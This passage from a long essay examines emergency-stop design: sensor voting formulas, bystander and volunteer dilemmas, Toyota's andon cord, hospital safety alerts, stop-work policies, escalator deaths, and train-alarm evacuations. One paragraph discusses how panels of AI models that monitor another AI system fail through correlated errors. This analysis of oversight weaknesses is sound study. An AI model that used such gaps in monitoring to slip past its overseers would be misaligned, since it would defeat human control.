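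Asking a worker to calculate how pessimistic she is relative to 19 colleagues is also in tension with the emergency-stop standard, under which a person should be able to press the button without considering the effects. The calculation uses up the time that the button was meant to save.

Groups can also reduce the unilateralist's curse by changing who decides. In Bostrom and colleagues' simulations with five members, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. Letting only the tallest member decide does nearly as well, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be an extreme optimist or pessimist. The tallest-decides rule is the most restricted form of stop, because only one person can use it. It removes the group's bias, but that person may be unavailable in an emergency.

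Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when the group can undo the act. The losses are then mostly the effort of undoing it, and perhaps the effort wasted when members who disagree keep reversing each other. A stop with a quick reset is reversible in this way. Restricting who can restart also prevents the repeated reversals, because someone who wants the system running can't just switch it on again.

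The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea of the curse by citing a concession in the original article that people who acted alone against the prevailing view have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that if a group already leans against acting alone, urging its members to conform would make things worse. This applies directly to stop buttons. In a factory where nine in ten witnesses do nothing, the group already leans against stopping, and telling each of them to be more hesitant would increase failures to stop, which are the most harmful error.

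People who do gain from a halt create a different problem. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) considers a project that benefits each of N parties by b if nobody vetoes it, while a party that vetoes gets a smaller private benefit, s. If each party thinks any other will refrain with probability q, holding back is worthwhile only when b·q^(N−1) is at least s, so q must be at least (s/b)^(1/(N−1)). If a veto is worth half as much as the project, each of two parties needs to be 50 percent confident in the other. With 20 parties, each needs to be 96 percent confident in every one of the others. Doubt about a single member can thus give everyone else a reason to veto first. This is unlikely on a factory floor, where workers rarely gain from halting the belt, but it could happen on a project that rival firms share.

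### How process plants let sensors vote

In chemical and gas plants, sensors often trigger the stop, which engineers call a *trip*. Engineers must also choose k and n for these sensors. In a *1-out-of-2* arrangement, the plant shuts down if either of two pressure sensors signals danger. A *2-out-of-2* arrangement requires both sensors to signal danger, and a *2-out-of-3* arrangement requires any two of three.

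A sensor can develop a hidden fault that would keep it silent in an emergency, or it can signal danger when there is none. Let λ be the yearly rate of hidden faults and T the time between tests that would reveal them. Because a fault appears on average halfway between two tests, a single sensor is not working for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is also its chance of missing an emergency. Let s be each sensor's yearly rate of false signals and D the time it takes to repair a sensor that gives one.

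The entries below follow from general formulas in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) and ignore faults that affect several sensors at once. The last two columns use invented values: a hidden fault every 50 years, a yearly test, a false signal every 10 years and a 72-hour repair.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Unwanted trips per year | Missed trips (example) | Time between unwanted trips (example) |
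|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | λT/2 | s | 1% | 10 years |
| 1-out-of-2 | (λT)²/3 | 2s | 0.013% | 5 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | λT | 2s²D | 2% | about 6,100 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | (λT)² | 6s²D | 0.04% | about 2,000 years |

The 2-out-of-3 entry for unwanted trips shows how the formulas work. The three sensors together give false signals at a rate of 3s. After one does, the probability that either of the other two also gives a false signal during the repair time D is 2sD. Multiplying the rate by this probability gives 6s²D, the rate of unwanted trips.

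A 2-out-of-3 rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, notes that it is no better than 1-out-of-2 at avoiding missed trips and no better than 2-out-of-2 at avoiding unwanted ones.

The improvement from voting does not carry over to people who usually fail to act. If three witnesses each hold back 90 percent of the time and two must press the button, they miss 97 percent of emergencies, while a lone witness with her own button would miss 90 percent. A majority vote is more reliable than a single voter only when the voters are right more often than not, which is a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem. A sensor that works 99 percent of the time easily meets that condition.

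Plants can also require a different number of devices to detect danger than to act on it. Ye describes a pipeline where the system trips only when two of three pressure sensors detect a problem, after which either of two valves can stop the flow. Requiring two sensors guards against a false reading, and the spare valve guards against a stuck one. A comparable arrangement for people would require two of them to agree that something is wrong, and then let any one of several switches stop the system.

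According to Ye, engineers tend to neglect unwanted trips and focus on missed ones. A major standard for process plants requires a maximum rate for unwanted trips but gives no formula. Unwanted trips can also cause missed ones, because operators may stop trusting a system that trips needlessly and bypass it. Every restart is also another chance for human error. U should include both effects, which an estimate based only on lost production omits.

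### Where independence fails

The sensor formulas multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent. But a cold night can freeze all three sensors, and one badly written manual can lead a technician to miscalibrate them all. Engineers therefore assume that some fraction β of faults, the *beta factor*, affects every sensor at once.

If β is 5 percent in the invented plant, the time between unwanted trips in the 2-out-of-3 arrangement drops from about 2,000 years to 184. Almost all of the remaining trips come from shared faults. Ye notes that once two sensors must agree, engineers can often ignore the independent part and use just β·s. The same β roughly doubles the chance of a missed trip, to 0.09 percent. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces the equations for missed trips from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.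 Their shared-fault term is the same for 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3, so switching between the two doesn't reduce it.

People also share false alarms, and requiring more than one press filters out individual mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose that in one month out of a hundred, a smell of burning from next door convinces everybody in the factory that the conveyor is on fire. Requiring two presses, or ten, won't prevent that unwanted stop.

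Shared errors could be a serious problem if the voters are AI models watching another AI system. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how shared errors affect a vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions, but the votes could not show which one.

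Both tests used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors that watch for danger. Still, they suggest that adding models to a panel improves safety much less than the formulas predict. If 15 similar monitors all miss the same warning sign, lowering the threshold to one doesn't help. It helps when one monitor detects a sign the others miss, but the operator then has to deal with every false alarm from all 15.

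Malicious users can deliberately coordinate to get around a rule that requires several people to agree to a stop. Suppose an AI service has a million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per month of trying to shut it down out of spite. If any one user can stop it, somebody succeeds in 63 percent of months. If ten users must agree and they act independently, the chance falls to about one in nine million. But if each spiteful user can open ten accounts, the chance returns to 63 percent. Ten friends acting together can also force a stop without any false accounts. A threshold therefore protects against coordinated misuse only if the system can tell people apart and recruiting accomplices is hard, or if each request to stop requires something of value, such as a deposit.

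Finally, witnesses can fail together because they are watching each other. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. The formula mⁿ implies that a crowd is safer than a lone witness, but it assumes that m, each person's chance of failing to act, stays the same as the crowd grows. Suppose a person alone fails to act half the time, but each person in a group of 20 fails 97 percent of the time because they expect somebody else to act. The group then misses 54 percent of emergencies, slightly more than one person alone.

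Waiting can even be rational, in a situation game theorists call the *volunteer's dilemma*. Every witness gains b if anyone stops the machine, but whoever presses loses c, for example through an awkward conversation with a manager. If each of n witnesses holds back with probability m, a witness is indifferent between pressing and waiting when the chance that nobody else will press, mⁿ⁻¹, equals c/b. So m is (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the same expression as in the veto problem, and the chance that nobody presses is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is a tenth of b, two witnesses miss 1 percent of emergencies and 20 miss nearly 9 percent. A lone witness in this model always presses, because she has nobody to wait for.

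## When workers may stop the work

The formulas so far treat a witness's chance of holding back as a fixed number. At work, that chance depends a good deal on what people expect to happen to them after they press. Toyota, a Seattle hospital and several hazardous industries have given ordinary workers the right to stop work, and some of those workers use it far more than others.

### Toyota's andon cord

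On Toyota's final-assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a rope called the *andon cord*, after the Japanese word for a lantern. The line does not stop at once:

1. The pull lights a lamp for her station on a signboard and sounds a tone, while the line keeps moving.
2. Her team leader goes to the station and helps with the problem.
3. If they solve it before the line reaches a fixed position, at the end of the current work cycle, the leader pulls the cord again and the line carries on.
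4. Otherwise the line stops at the fixed position.

According to LeanBlog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the booklet gives two reasons for the delay between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping. The delay gives the supervisor time to resolve the problem, and it keeps the stations in step with one another if the line does stop. It lasts perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to LeanBlog (2026), which draws on Liker and Meier's handbook *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. Leaders resolve most problems in that time, so nobody has to restart the line or bring the stations back into step.

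After a worker pulls the cord, the line stops if the team leader does nothing, whereas under a rule that requires two people to press, the machine keeps running if the second person does nothing. An absent leader therefore causes an unwanted stop rather than a missed one. The leader can cause a missed stop only by coming to look and wrongly clearing a real problem.

A half-minute delay is tolerable for a loose bolt, but a worker who sees a sleeve caught in the rollers needs the red button to stop the machine immediately. Stopping an AI agent that is deleting files can also be urgent, because the agent may finish before anyone arrives.

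Published figures for how often workers pull the cord at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, differ widely. A passage quoted by LeanBlog (2007) puts it at 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, took a figure of 5,000 times a day from the plant's virtual tour, at a time when the plant built 2,000 vehicles a day. Over a five-day week, that is more than twelve times as many. The two figures may come from different years or different ways of counting. Both are far higher than the figure for Ford, where workers pulled the cord about twice a week, according to a 2007 BBC report cited in LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012).

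These figures count pulls, and far fewer pulls end in a stop. LeanBlog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan during which workers pulled the cords almost constantly and the line stopped once. One visit can't establish a rate, but this observation fits the system's design. If leaders cleared 99 of every 100 pulls, to take an invented figure, 2,000 pulls a week would produce 20 stops.

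This arrangement needs a lot of staff. The plant in Japan had about one team leader for every eight workers, and part of the leader's job was to be free when the lamp lit. LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) reports that when companies install the cord without the leaders, supervisors are busy making parts or sitting in meetings, managers treat each interruption as a failure to meet the production target, and workers stop pulling the cord. That is a practitioner's judgment rather than a measurement, but it would explain how two car makers with the same device could differ by a factor of a thousand in how often workers pulled it.

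### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

In 2002, executives of Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, visited Toyota and decided to copy the cord. *Safety Crusade*, the Virginia Mason Institute's admiring history of the project, records an early worry that mistakes in health care were so common the hospital would never get its "line" started again.

Under the system, any staff member who sees a danger to a patient must halt the activity and report the danger by telephone or online as a *patient safety alert*. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), a safety specialist then ranks the alert by the likelihood of harm and recurrence. Red alerts, the most serious, require an immediate investigation and must be resolved within 24 hours. Orange alerts must be resolved within 72 hours and yellow alerts within a week. For a red alert, a senior executive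 goes to the scene and decides whether the people involved should stop working, temporarily or permanently.

The hospital made alerts easy to raise and hard to dismiss. In the early years, an executive could not reject an alert alone. The senior vice president for quality, Cathie Furman, had to agree that the event didn't merit one, and if she was unsure, the question went to the chief executive.

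Since January 2007, the executive responsible for a red alert has also had to present it to a committee of the hospital's board, and the alert stays open until the board is satisfied that the problem won't recur. Furman said executives sometimes just wanted to be rid of an alert, and that the board sometimes sent them back to do more. Like the independent review at Salem, this requirement gives the decision to people under less pressure to move on.

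In its published accounts, the hospital does not give anyone authority to restart a halted procedure, which is a separate decision from closing an alert. A patient under anaesthetic cannot reasonably wait for a board committee, so presumably the clinicians and the responding executive decide together.

According to informal surveys, by the start of 2004 all staff knew what an alert was, and about a third had reported one. In November of that year, Mary McClinton came to the hospital for treatment of a brain aneurysm. Three steel bowls on the preparation table held contrast dye, saline and a skin antiseptic, all of them clear. A technician put the antiseptic in a syringe labelled as dye, and a radiologist injected it. McClinton died 19 days later.

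Robert Caplan, a doctor at the hospital, later said that people had come into the room beforehand, looked at the setup and wondered whether it was safe. None of them spoke up. After a death, people may remember their doubts as stronger than they were, but by Caplan's account, staff missed a chance to stop even though everyone at the hospital knew they had permission to.

Staff gave several reasons for staying silent. Some had reported problems before and seen nothing change. Others expected their colleagues to shun them, or thought reporting took too long. Nurses feared angering doctors, and doctors were reluctant to go against other doctors.

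One nurse's experience shows that the fear was reasonable. She noticed that a patient due for chemotherapy had not had the heart scan and urine test that the protocol required. The doctor told her to begin anyway. She phoned the chief of cancer services, who agreed with her and told the doctor so. The doctor then phoned her and verbally abused her. When she reported this, the chief filed an alert, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated his conduct. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person, and the story spread quickly through the hospital.

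Reports rose steeply in the following years. The hospital had counted more than 15,000 alerts by about 2010 and received the 50,000th in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. By the end of 2014 it was averaging 879 alerts, apparently per month, since the target was 1,000 a month.

Part of the rise came from a change of definition. In February 2005, after long arguments about which events were "significant" enough, the hospital began to count every concern about a patient's safety or well-being, including an out-of-date tuna sandwich and loose tape on a stair. Only about 1 percent of alerts were red. If that share held in 2014, 879 alerts a month would include about nine red ones. The totals are therefore good evidence that people report more, but much weaker evidence that they halt more procedures.

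The Institute also reports that professional liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015. But there is no comparison hospital, and Virginia Mason made other changes as well. It tied executives' pay to safety improvements and began to apologize promptly to injured patients, which could reduce claims even if injuries stayed the same.

### Stop-work authority in gas and water

Many firms in hazardous industries have a written *stop-work authority*, a policy that lets any worker halt a task that seems unsafe. Workers often have to sign a pledge that they will use it.

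*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) draws on ten focus groups with liquefied petroleum gas workers in various roles. It found that willingness to stop was not enough, because the decision also depended on procedures, equipment and other people. Workers could fear how others would respond, disagree about whether the task was dangerous, or doubt that anyone would believe them. Experience and job security also mattered. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a student thesis based on six interviews in Western Canada, likewise concluded that stop work schemes operate differently from how companies advertise them.

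Interviews and focus groups collect what people remember and are willing to say, sometimes in front of colleagues. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on observation instead. During a three-month study of a water company, the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten workers in all, as they fixed burst mains and leaking pipes. He had no particular expectations about stopping, and took up the topic because the crews stopped so often.

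On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Workers who travelled alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They usually called the scheduling office to explain what the job needed, and the office sent someone else. Nobody asked them to defend the decision. New workers swapped advice about which jobs to hand over as part of learning the trade.

The study counts any job that a crew didn't finish at the planned time with its usual members, so it covers much more than safety stops. Crews handed jobs over because another crew had better tools, because their shift was ending, or because the repair would have cut off a neighbourhood's water at dinner time. Some of those decisions also made the work safer, as when a job needed more people or a worker was tired, but the crews didn't think of them as safety decisions.

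Formal checklists had much less influence. Workers were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet every item, yet all but one of the crews said that at least one of that day's checklists contained something impossible. They carried on because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. A worker found that a leak lay inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed a railway observer, and called the office to arrange one. Unlike stopping over an impossible item, this stop would get the job done more safely.

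Crews were more reluctant to stop when they could see the consequences. If they had already dug a hole, they would have to fill it in or leave it open as a danger to the public. They also felt pressure to finish when customers had no water. Workers at the most remote depot, who tended to hear what happened to the jobs they had handed over, talked most about the burden on their colleagues.

### Landings that pilots should abandon

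Airline pilots have a more definite rule than the water crews. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled on its path by a set point before landing, the approach is *unstable*, and the crew must climb away and try again (*go around*). In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that crews went around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. It said this was partly because pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and partly because airline managers did little when crews ignored them.

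Pilots have the authority to stop here, since the rule obliges them to. But a go-around uses fuel, delays the passengers and may need explaining, while most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing. A pilot who continues and lands safely learns that continuing works. The rule is deliberately set to trigger well before an accident becomes likely, so many of the other 97 percent broke it without being in real danger. A rule like that is harder to maintain, because the people who follow it will rarely see proof that they needed to.

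### Permission and its price

Under the earlier break-even rule, a worker who was certain of danger would always stop, because only unwanted stops counted against her. But the nurse at Virginia Mason was right about the missing tests, and the doctor abused her anyway.

The volunteer's dilemma included a personal cost of this kind, *c*, set against a gain *b*, but its witnesses had no doubt that the danger was real. If a worker is unsure and puts the probability of danger at *d*, stopping is worth it to her personally when

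d > c / b

With b at 10 and c at 1, she stops when she thinks danger is at least 10 percent likely. If c rises to 5, she waits until it is 50 percent likely. If c is 12, she never stops, even when she is certain. People often act better than this calculation predicts, as the nurse did, but a safety system that depends on courage will miss cases where the witness has only an average amount of it.

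Formal permission removes one part of c, the punishment for acting without authority. It doesn't affect a superior's temper, the lost output or the extra work for colleagues. But Havinga and colleagues point out that stop-work policies often turn the right to stop into a duty, which lets a company hold the worker responsible if an accident happens. She can then be blamed whether or not she stops, with a signed pledge as evidence.

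But personal risk does not explain every failure to act. Perez describes riders who walked past a man trapped in an escalator, and they had no manager to fear.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training people to be assertive is the most familiar remedy. Aviation crews have learned this for decades as part of crew resource management, which teaches them to work together and question their superiors. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which such programmes made people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises, but a trainee in an exercise doesn't have to work with the same captain the next week. They also report that reviews of crew resource management as a whole have not found that it improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere.

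A written policy helps somewhat. Workers in the focus groups held by Weber and colleagues said they could cite it as their reason for stopping, which is easier than telling a colleague that his work looks dangerous. Hospital staff interviewed for *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a Romanian study, got a similar benefit from informal rules. An intensive care nurse stopped and asked for confirmation whenever a label didn't match a chart or a patient didn't match a wristband. Her colleagues recognized the rule and accepted the delay, so she didn't have to argue at length. The hospital's incident records didn't include the errors caught this way, so nobody knows how many there were.

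The better-supported remedies change what happens after someone stops the work. At Toyota a leader comes to help, and at Virginia Mason an executive comes, thanks the person and gets the problem fixed. Furman thought the fix mattered most, because staff who saw an old annoyance disappear began to believe in the system. The evidence for Toyota compares very different companies, and the evidence for Virginia Mason compares the hospital's earlier and later years. Both comparisons show that people speak up much more under these arrangements, but they can't show whether the response caused the difference or how many accidents it prevented.

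Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers another way to get the job done, such as a specialist crew that can take over. Their evidence comes from one company, and they are careful about generalizing from it, but it has the advantage of being based on direct observation of workers' decisions. It also suggests that this approach may not work in emergencies, because the water crews depended on having someone to hand the work to. When a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, they consulted the scheduling office and carried on.

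## When the public may stop a machine

The water crews, nurses and assembly workers all had training, colleagues they would see again and a manager to answer to. Riders on a public escalator usually have none of these, yet any of them may press its red stop button. Riders hold back for different reasons than the workers did, and a few press the button for fun. Transport operators have tried several ways to discourage needless stops, some of which have made it harder to get help.

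### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, lost his balance at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the moving steps, tightening his shirt around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez reports, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. At 5:21 an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) stopped the escalator. McCluskey had no pulse by then and died ten days later.

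The staff had missed the emergency too. The MBTA's general manager, Phil Eng, said the inspector on duty had started at 4:45 and was still working through the checklist for opening the station. So for more than twenty minutes, McCluskey's only protection was a stop control that anyone could use.

The two riders who pulled at him weren't indifferent, but they didn't use the button. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine of every ten public conflicts, which suggests that Davis's case was unusual. A fight is easier to recognize than an accident, though, and a person hurrying for a dawn train may assume that a man lying at the foot of an escalator is asleep or drunk. A sign on the wall is mainly useful for witnesses who try to help without thinking of the button, and less useful for those who don't notice the danger or decide not to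 get involved.

After McCluskey's death, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator themselves. On July 31 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and she hurt a hand. The person ahead of her hit the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. An MBTA spokesperson, quoted by Elevator World (2026), said that "any member of the public" could stop an escalator in an emergency. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes another entrapment on the MBTA's system in June, in which passers-by pressed the button and the trapped person escaped unhurt.

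The campaign may deserve some of the credit, though two minutes is still a long time for someone who can't breathe. We can't tell from three incidents how much the campaign helped. In May, Boston news outlets published the surveillance video of the February accident, and the video may have taught more people about the button than the campaign did. The rider in July also had someone directly in front of her. A fair test would count needless presses too, since a campaign that tells everyone where the button is will reach people who might press it as a joke.

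### Washington's unadvertised buttons

Washington's transit authority, by contrast, once chose not to publicize the stop buttons on its escalators, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, according to a 1989 newspaper report that Perez cites.

The fear was reasonable, but hiding a button hinders rescuers more than pranksters. A prankster has plenty of time to find it and can ask friends where it is, while a rescuer has a few seconds and has probably never looked for it before. The rules let anyone in Washington press the button, but because it was hidden, in practice only staff and the few riders who knew about it could.

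Staff can use such a stop well if they are watching. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), from the commission that oversees the safety of Washington's Metrorail, describes a rider with a pushcart who fell backwards near the bottom of a rising escalator. The station manager stopped the escalator about 57 seconds later and went to help. That was far quicker than at Davis in February, and somewhat quicker than the public was there in July. Staff are a good backup, but their speed depends on where they are and what else they are doing.

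An operator can also make the stop less dangerous. For non-emergencies, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest gradually over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The button available to the public stopped the steps abruptly, which was more dangerous.

At a typical escalator speed of half a metre per second, steps that slow evenly over 1.5 metres take about six seconds to stop. Someone standing on them would barely stumble, but someone whose shirt is caught in the machinery could have up to another 1.5 metres of cloth pulled in. An abrupt stop would protect the caught rider better but put standing riders at more risk of falling. Because the stop button can't detect whether anyone is caught, its designers have to favour one group.

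A stop button that anyone can press also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a rider falls because the escalator stopped, whoever pressed the button may have left the building, and the operator can say that anybody could have done it. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, a 1997 case in which a Maryland court would not infer from the accident alone that the escalator's operator had been careless. The injured rider may have nobody to sue, and a prankster has little reason to fear being caught.

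### False alarms on trains

A needless stop on an escalator mostly affects the people standing on it, but one on a railway also delays the trains behind. In 2018, passengers on Greater Anglia, a train company in the east of England, set off emergency alarms without good reason 219 times, some because they had fallen asleep and missed their station. The alarms caused about 4,100 minutes of delays, an average of about 19 minutes each, according to Gazette (2019), a local newspaper.

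Much of the delay comes from restarting. RailStaff, a trade magazine, explains that the driver must stop the train and sometimes walk back through it to find out what happened and reset the alarm. A passenger can pull a handle in a second, but on a long train it may take the driver several minutes just to reach the right carriage.

Railways have long threatened to fine passengers who misuse emergency handles. In 1933, the handle on a London train carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Greater Anglia's passengers now face fines of up to £1,000. London's byelaws forbid anyone to set off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who stops a train after honestly mistaking steam for smoke has probably not broken the law.

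The fines probably don't achieve much. RailStaff counted 89 alarms on Greater Anglia between April 1 and September 4, 2021. At that pace there would be about 207 in a year, compared with 219 in 2018, even though fewer people were travelling because of the pandemic. The two counts may not cover quite the same incidents, so the comparison is rough. The average delay fell more clearly, from 19 minutes to 12.

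About 13 percent of the 2021 alarms came from passengers who wanted help. They weren't malicious, and a fine is a poor way to deal with their problem. Hello Rayo's *Incorrect use of alarms caused 30 hours of delays in six months* gives similar examples from South Western Railway, another British operator. One passenger caused an 8-minute delay by pulling the alarm after supposedly dropping a phone out of the window. Another caused a 17-minute delay because they were worried about an unattended bag.

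The company classed both as improper, but the passenger with the bag had a serious worry and picked the wrong way to report it. South Western Railway suggests speaking to the guard, using a help point at the next station or texting the transport police. Like the scheduling office that the water crews could call, these options let people act on a concern that deserves attention but doesn't justify stopping a train. They work only if passengers know about them, and the handle is usually easier to see than a telephone number.

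A warning about fines can also discourage a passenger who is right to pull the handle. She may smell burning but not know whether a magistrate would call that reasonable cause. The byelaw protects her if she is mistaken in good faith, but the old notice on the handle included only the penalty.

### From a brake to a message

Railways have also changed what the alarm does. An 1868 British law required only that passengers have a means of communicating with the crew. By 1933 the instruction on the handle was to pull it "to stop train". The modern alarm stops the train only in some places. On the London Underground, pulling it applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Anywhere else, it alerts the driver, and the train carries on to the next station. The driver can talk to the passengers in the carriage through a loudspeaker and microphone, called the *talkback*.

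*Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains that staff can best deal with an emergency on a train when it is in a station. A train that stops between stations may be in a narrow tunnel beside a live electric rail, where passengers can't safely get out and helpers can't easily reach them. Stopping there immediately could make a fire or a heart attack worse.

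This is close to Toyota's solution. After someone pulls the andon cord, the assembly line keeps running until it reaches a fixed position, just as the train keeps running to a platform after someone pulls the alarm. The designers of both systems chose the safe stopping places in advance, so the person pulling doesn't need to know where they are. But a Toyota worker's team leader arrives within seconds, while a passenger depends on a driver who may be a hundred metres away, behind a locked door and busy driving.

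### Two trains that stopped half out of the station

In two incidents on the London Underground, in 2013 and 2023, passengers smelled burning as their train left a station, pulled the alarm, and then escaped by dangerous routes when nobody seemed to respond. The figures for the 2023 incident come from RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024).

| | Holland Park, August 2013 | Clapham Common, May 2023 |
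|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled before the alarm stopped the train | about 5 metres | about 35 metres |
| Part of the train in the tunnel | part of the first of 8 cars | the first 2 of 6 cars |
| First passengers climb out | after 100 seconds | after about 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| Staff begin to open the doors | after about 3 minutes | after 4 minutes 38 seconds |
| Passengers who got out by themselves | about 13 | about 100 of 500 |

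The smoke at Holland Park came mainly from an electrical fault in a motor, and at Clapham Common it probably came from dirt heating up on part of the braking equipment. Neither train was on fire. The way passengers got out was much more dangerous than the smoke. At Holland Park some of them, including at least two children, climbed over the barriers between the cars, where they could have fallen onto the track. At Clapham Common people broke windows and climbed out onto a platform less than four metres wide, with tracks on both sides.

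In both cases part of the train was still at the platform, so the alarm worked as a brake and stopped the train within seconds. The design that turned the alarm into a message was therefore not to blame. The trouble started afterwards, partly because of where the trains had stopped. Under London Underground's rules, the driver of a train that is entirely at a platform opens the doors first and investigates later. These trains had moved a few metres and had one end in the tunnel, where opening all the doors could have let people out beside the live rail. The driver therefore had to investigate first.

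The driver at Holland Park had 20 years' experience and had handled five alarms since 2009, each involving a single handle. This time, seven alarms sounded in almost three minutes. Passengers shouted through the talkback that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". He mistook the new alarms for the first one sounding again. Pressing the talkback button during a new alarm also disconnected him from the carriage he had been speaking to and connected him to the latest one, without any indication. He may have told one carriage that he was coming to help when he meant to tell another.

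He then left his cab to investigate and did not take his radio. On the station's cameras, two controllers were watching people climb out. They called him repeatedly but couldn't reach him for about two minutes. Each alarm had interrupted his attempt to understand the others, so he learned less as more of them went off.

At Clapham Common the driver also struggled to hear what passengers were saying. The driver decided it was a routine case of "brake dust", so did not make an emergency call and kept trying to reach a controller who was busy with another incident. The passengers heard no announcement for about four and a half minutes.

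Silence meant something very different to railway staff a century earlier. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, a driver warned to stop by an explosive charge on the rail had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The passengers on both trains interpreted silence much as the 1898 rules did. At Holland Park, one of them took the lack of an announcement to mean that something had happened to the driver.

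### Permission to open the doors

A station assistant reached the platform at Clapham Common within about two minutes and could have opened the doors from outside by turning a valve. The rule book allowed this without permission in an emergency, but it did not define an emergency, and RAIB found no sign that the assistant knew of the exception. The assistant radioed the station manager for permission. The manager was upstairs beside a noisy road, closing the station gates as the evacuation plan required.

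The assistant first asked for permission to open the doors at 17:44:59. About half a minute later, someone on the platform broke the first window. The assistant called three more times, reporting that passengers were panicking and then that they were climbing out. At 17:47:20, two minutes and 21 seconds after the first request, a member of the control staff told the assistant to open the doors, and the assistant began at once.

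Any of the 500 passengers on this train could stop it, but almost nobody believed they were allowed to let the passengers out. "Anyone may stop, few may restart" does not mention who may release people. Restricting restarts is sensible because a stopped machine is supposed to be safe, so waiting only loses time. But people inside a stopped train may feel unsafe, and may actually be in danger. A site can restrict who may restart a machine without also restricting who may rescue people. ISO's emergency-stop standard reflects this distinction by requiring that the stop not interfere with releasing trapped people.

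The station also had a separate alarm, with six help points that each had a fire button for the public. If people pressed the buttons at two of them, a recorded message told everybody to leave the station. This two-of-six rule, like those used in process plants, guards against a single prankster emptying the station. At Clapham Common the alarm worked as designed but made things worse on the train. People on the platform, and possibly some on the train, heard an instruction to leave immediately while the train doors stayed shut. The two systems had been designed for different emergencies and gave incompatible instructions.

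After the first evacuation, London Underground added a scenario with a suspected fire and escaping passengers to its drivers' training, but dropped it in 2016, three years before the Clapham Common driver trained. RAIB had also recommended a review of the alarm's design. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*, London Underground carried out the review and proposed no further action. RAIB made three more recommendations after Clapham Common. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the rail regulator, listed two of them as still open, those on staff training and on assessing risks at particular stations.

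Better announcements might have prevented both escapes. RAIB mentions an incident at South Kensington station in November 2013, when a train produced heavier smoke than at Holland Park and passengers reportedly stayed calm. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that smoke alone does not make people climb out of trains.

### Driverless taxis and traffic cones

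A driverless taxi has no driver for the public to signal. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled such cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, presumably because a car designed to avoid obstacles will not drive off with one in front of its sensors. The cones let anyone stop a car, though the operators had never meant to allow this.

A cone is close to useless as an emergency stop, because a person can put one on a stationary car but not on a moving car that is about to hit them. It also doesn't work like the latch on a red button, since removing it takes no more authority than placing it. Once the cone is off, the operator's software and procedures determine whether the car can drive away.

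The cones also raise a problem that hardly comes up on escalators. When people disagree about whether a machine should exist, an open stop lets any of them veto it. After someone stops an escalator, people can look at the steps and agree on whether anybody was caught. Inspecting a particular car would not have settled whether stopping it was necessary, because the protesters objected to having the cars on the streets at all and saw every stop as justified, while the operator saw every one as unwanted.

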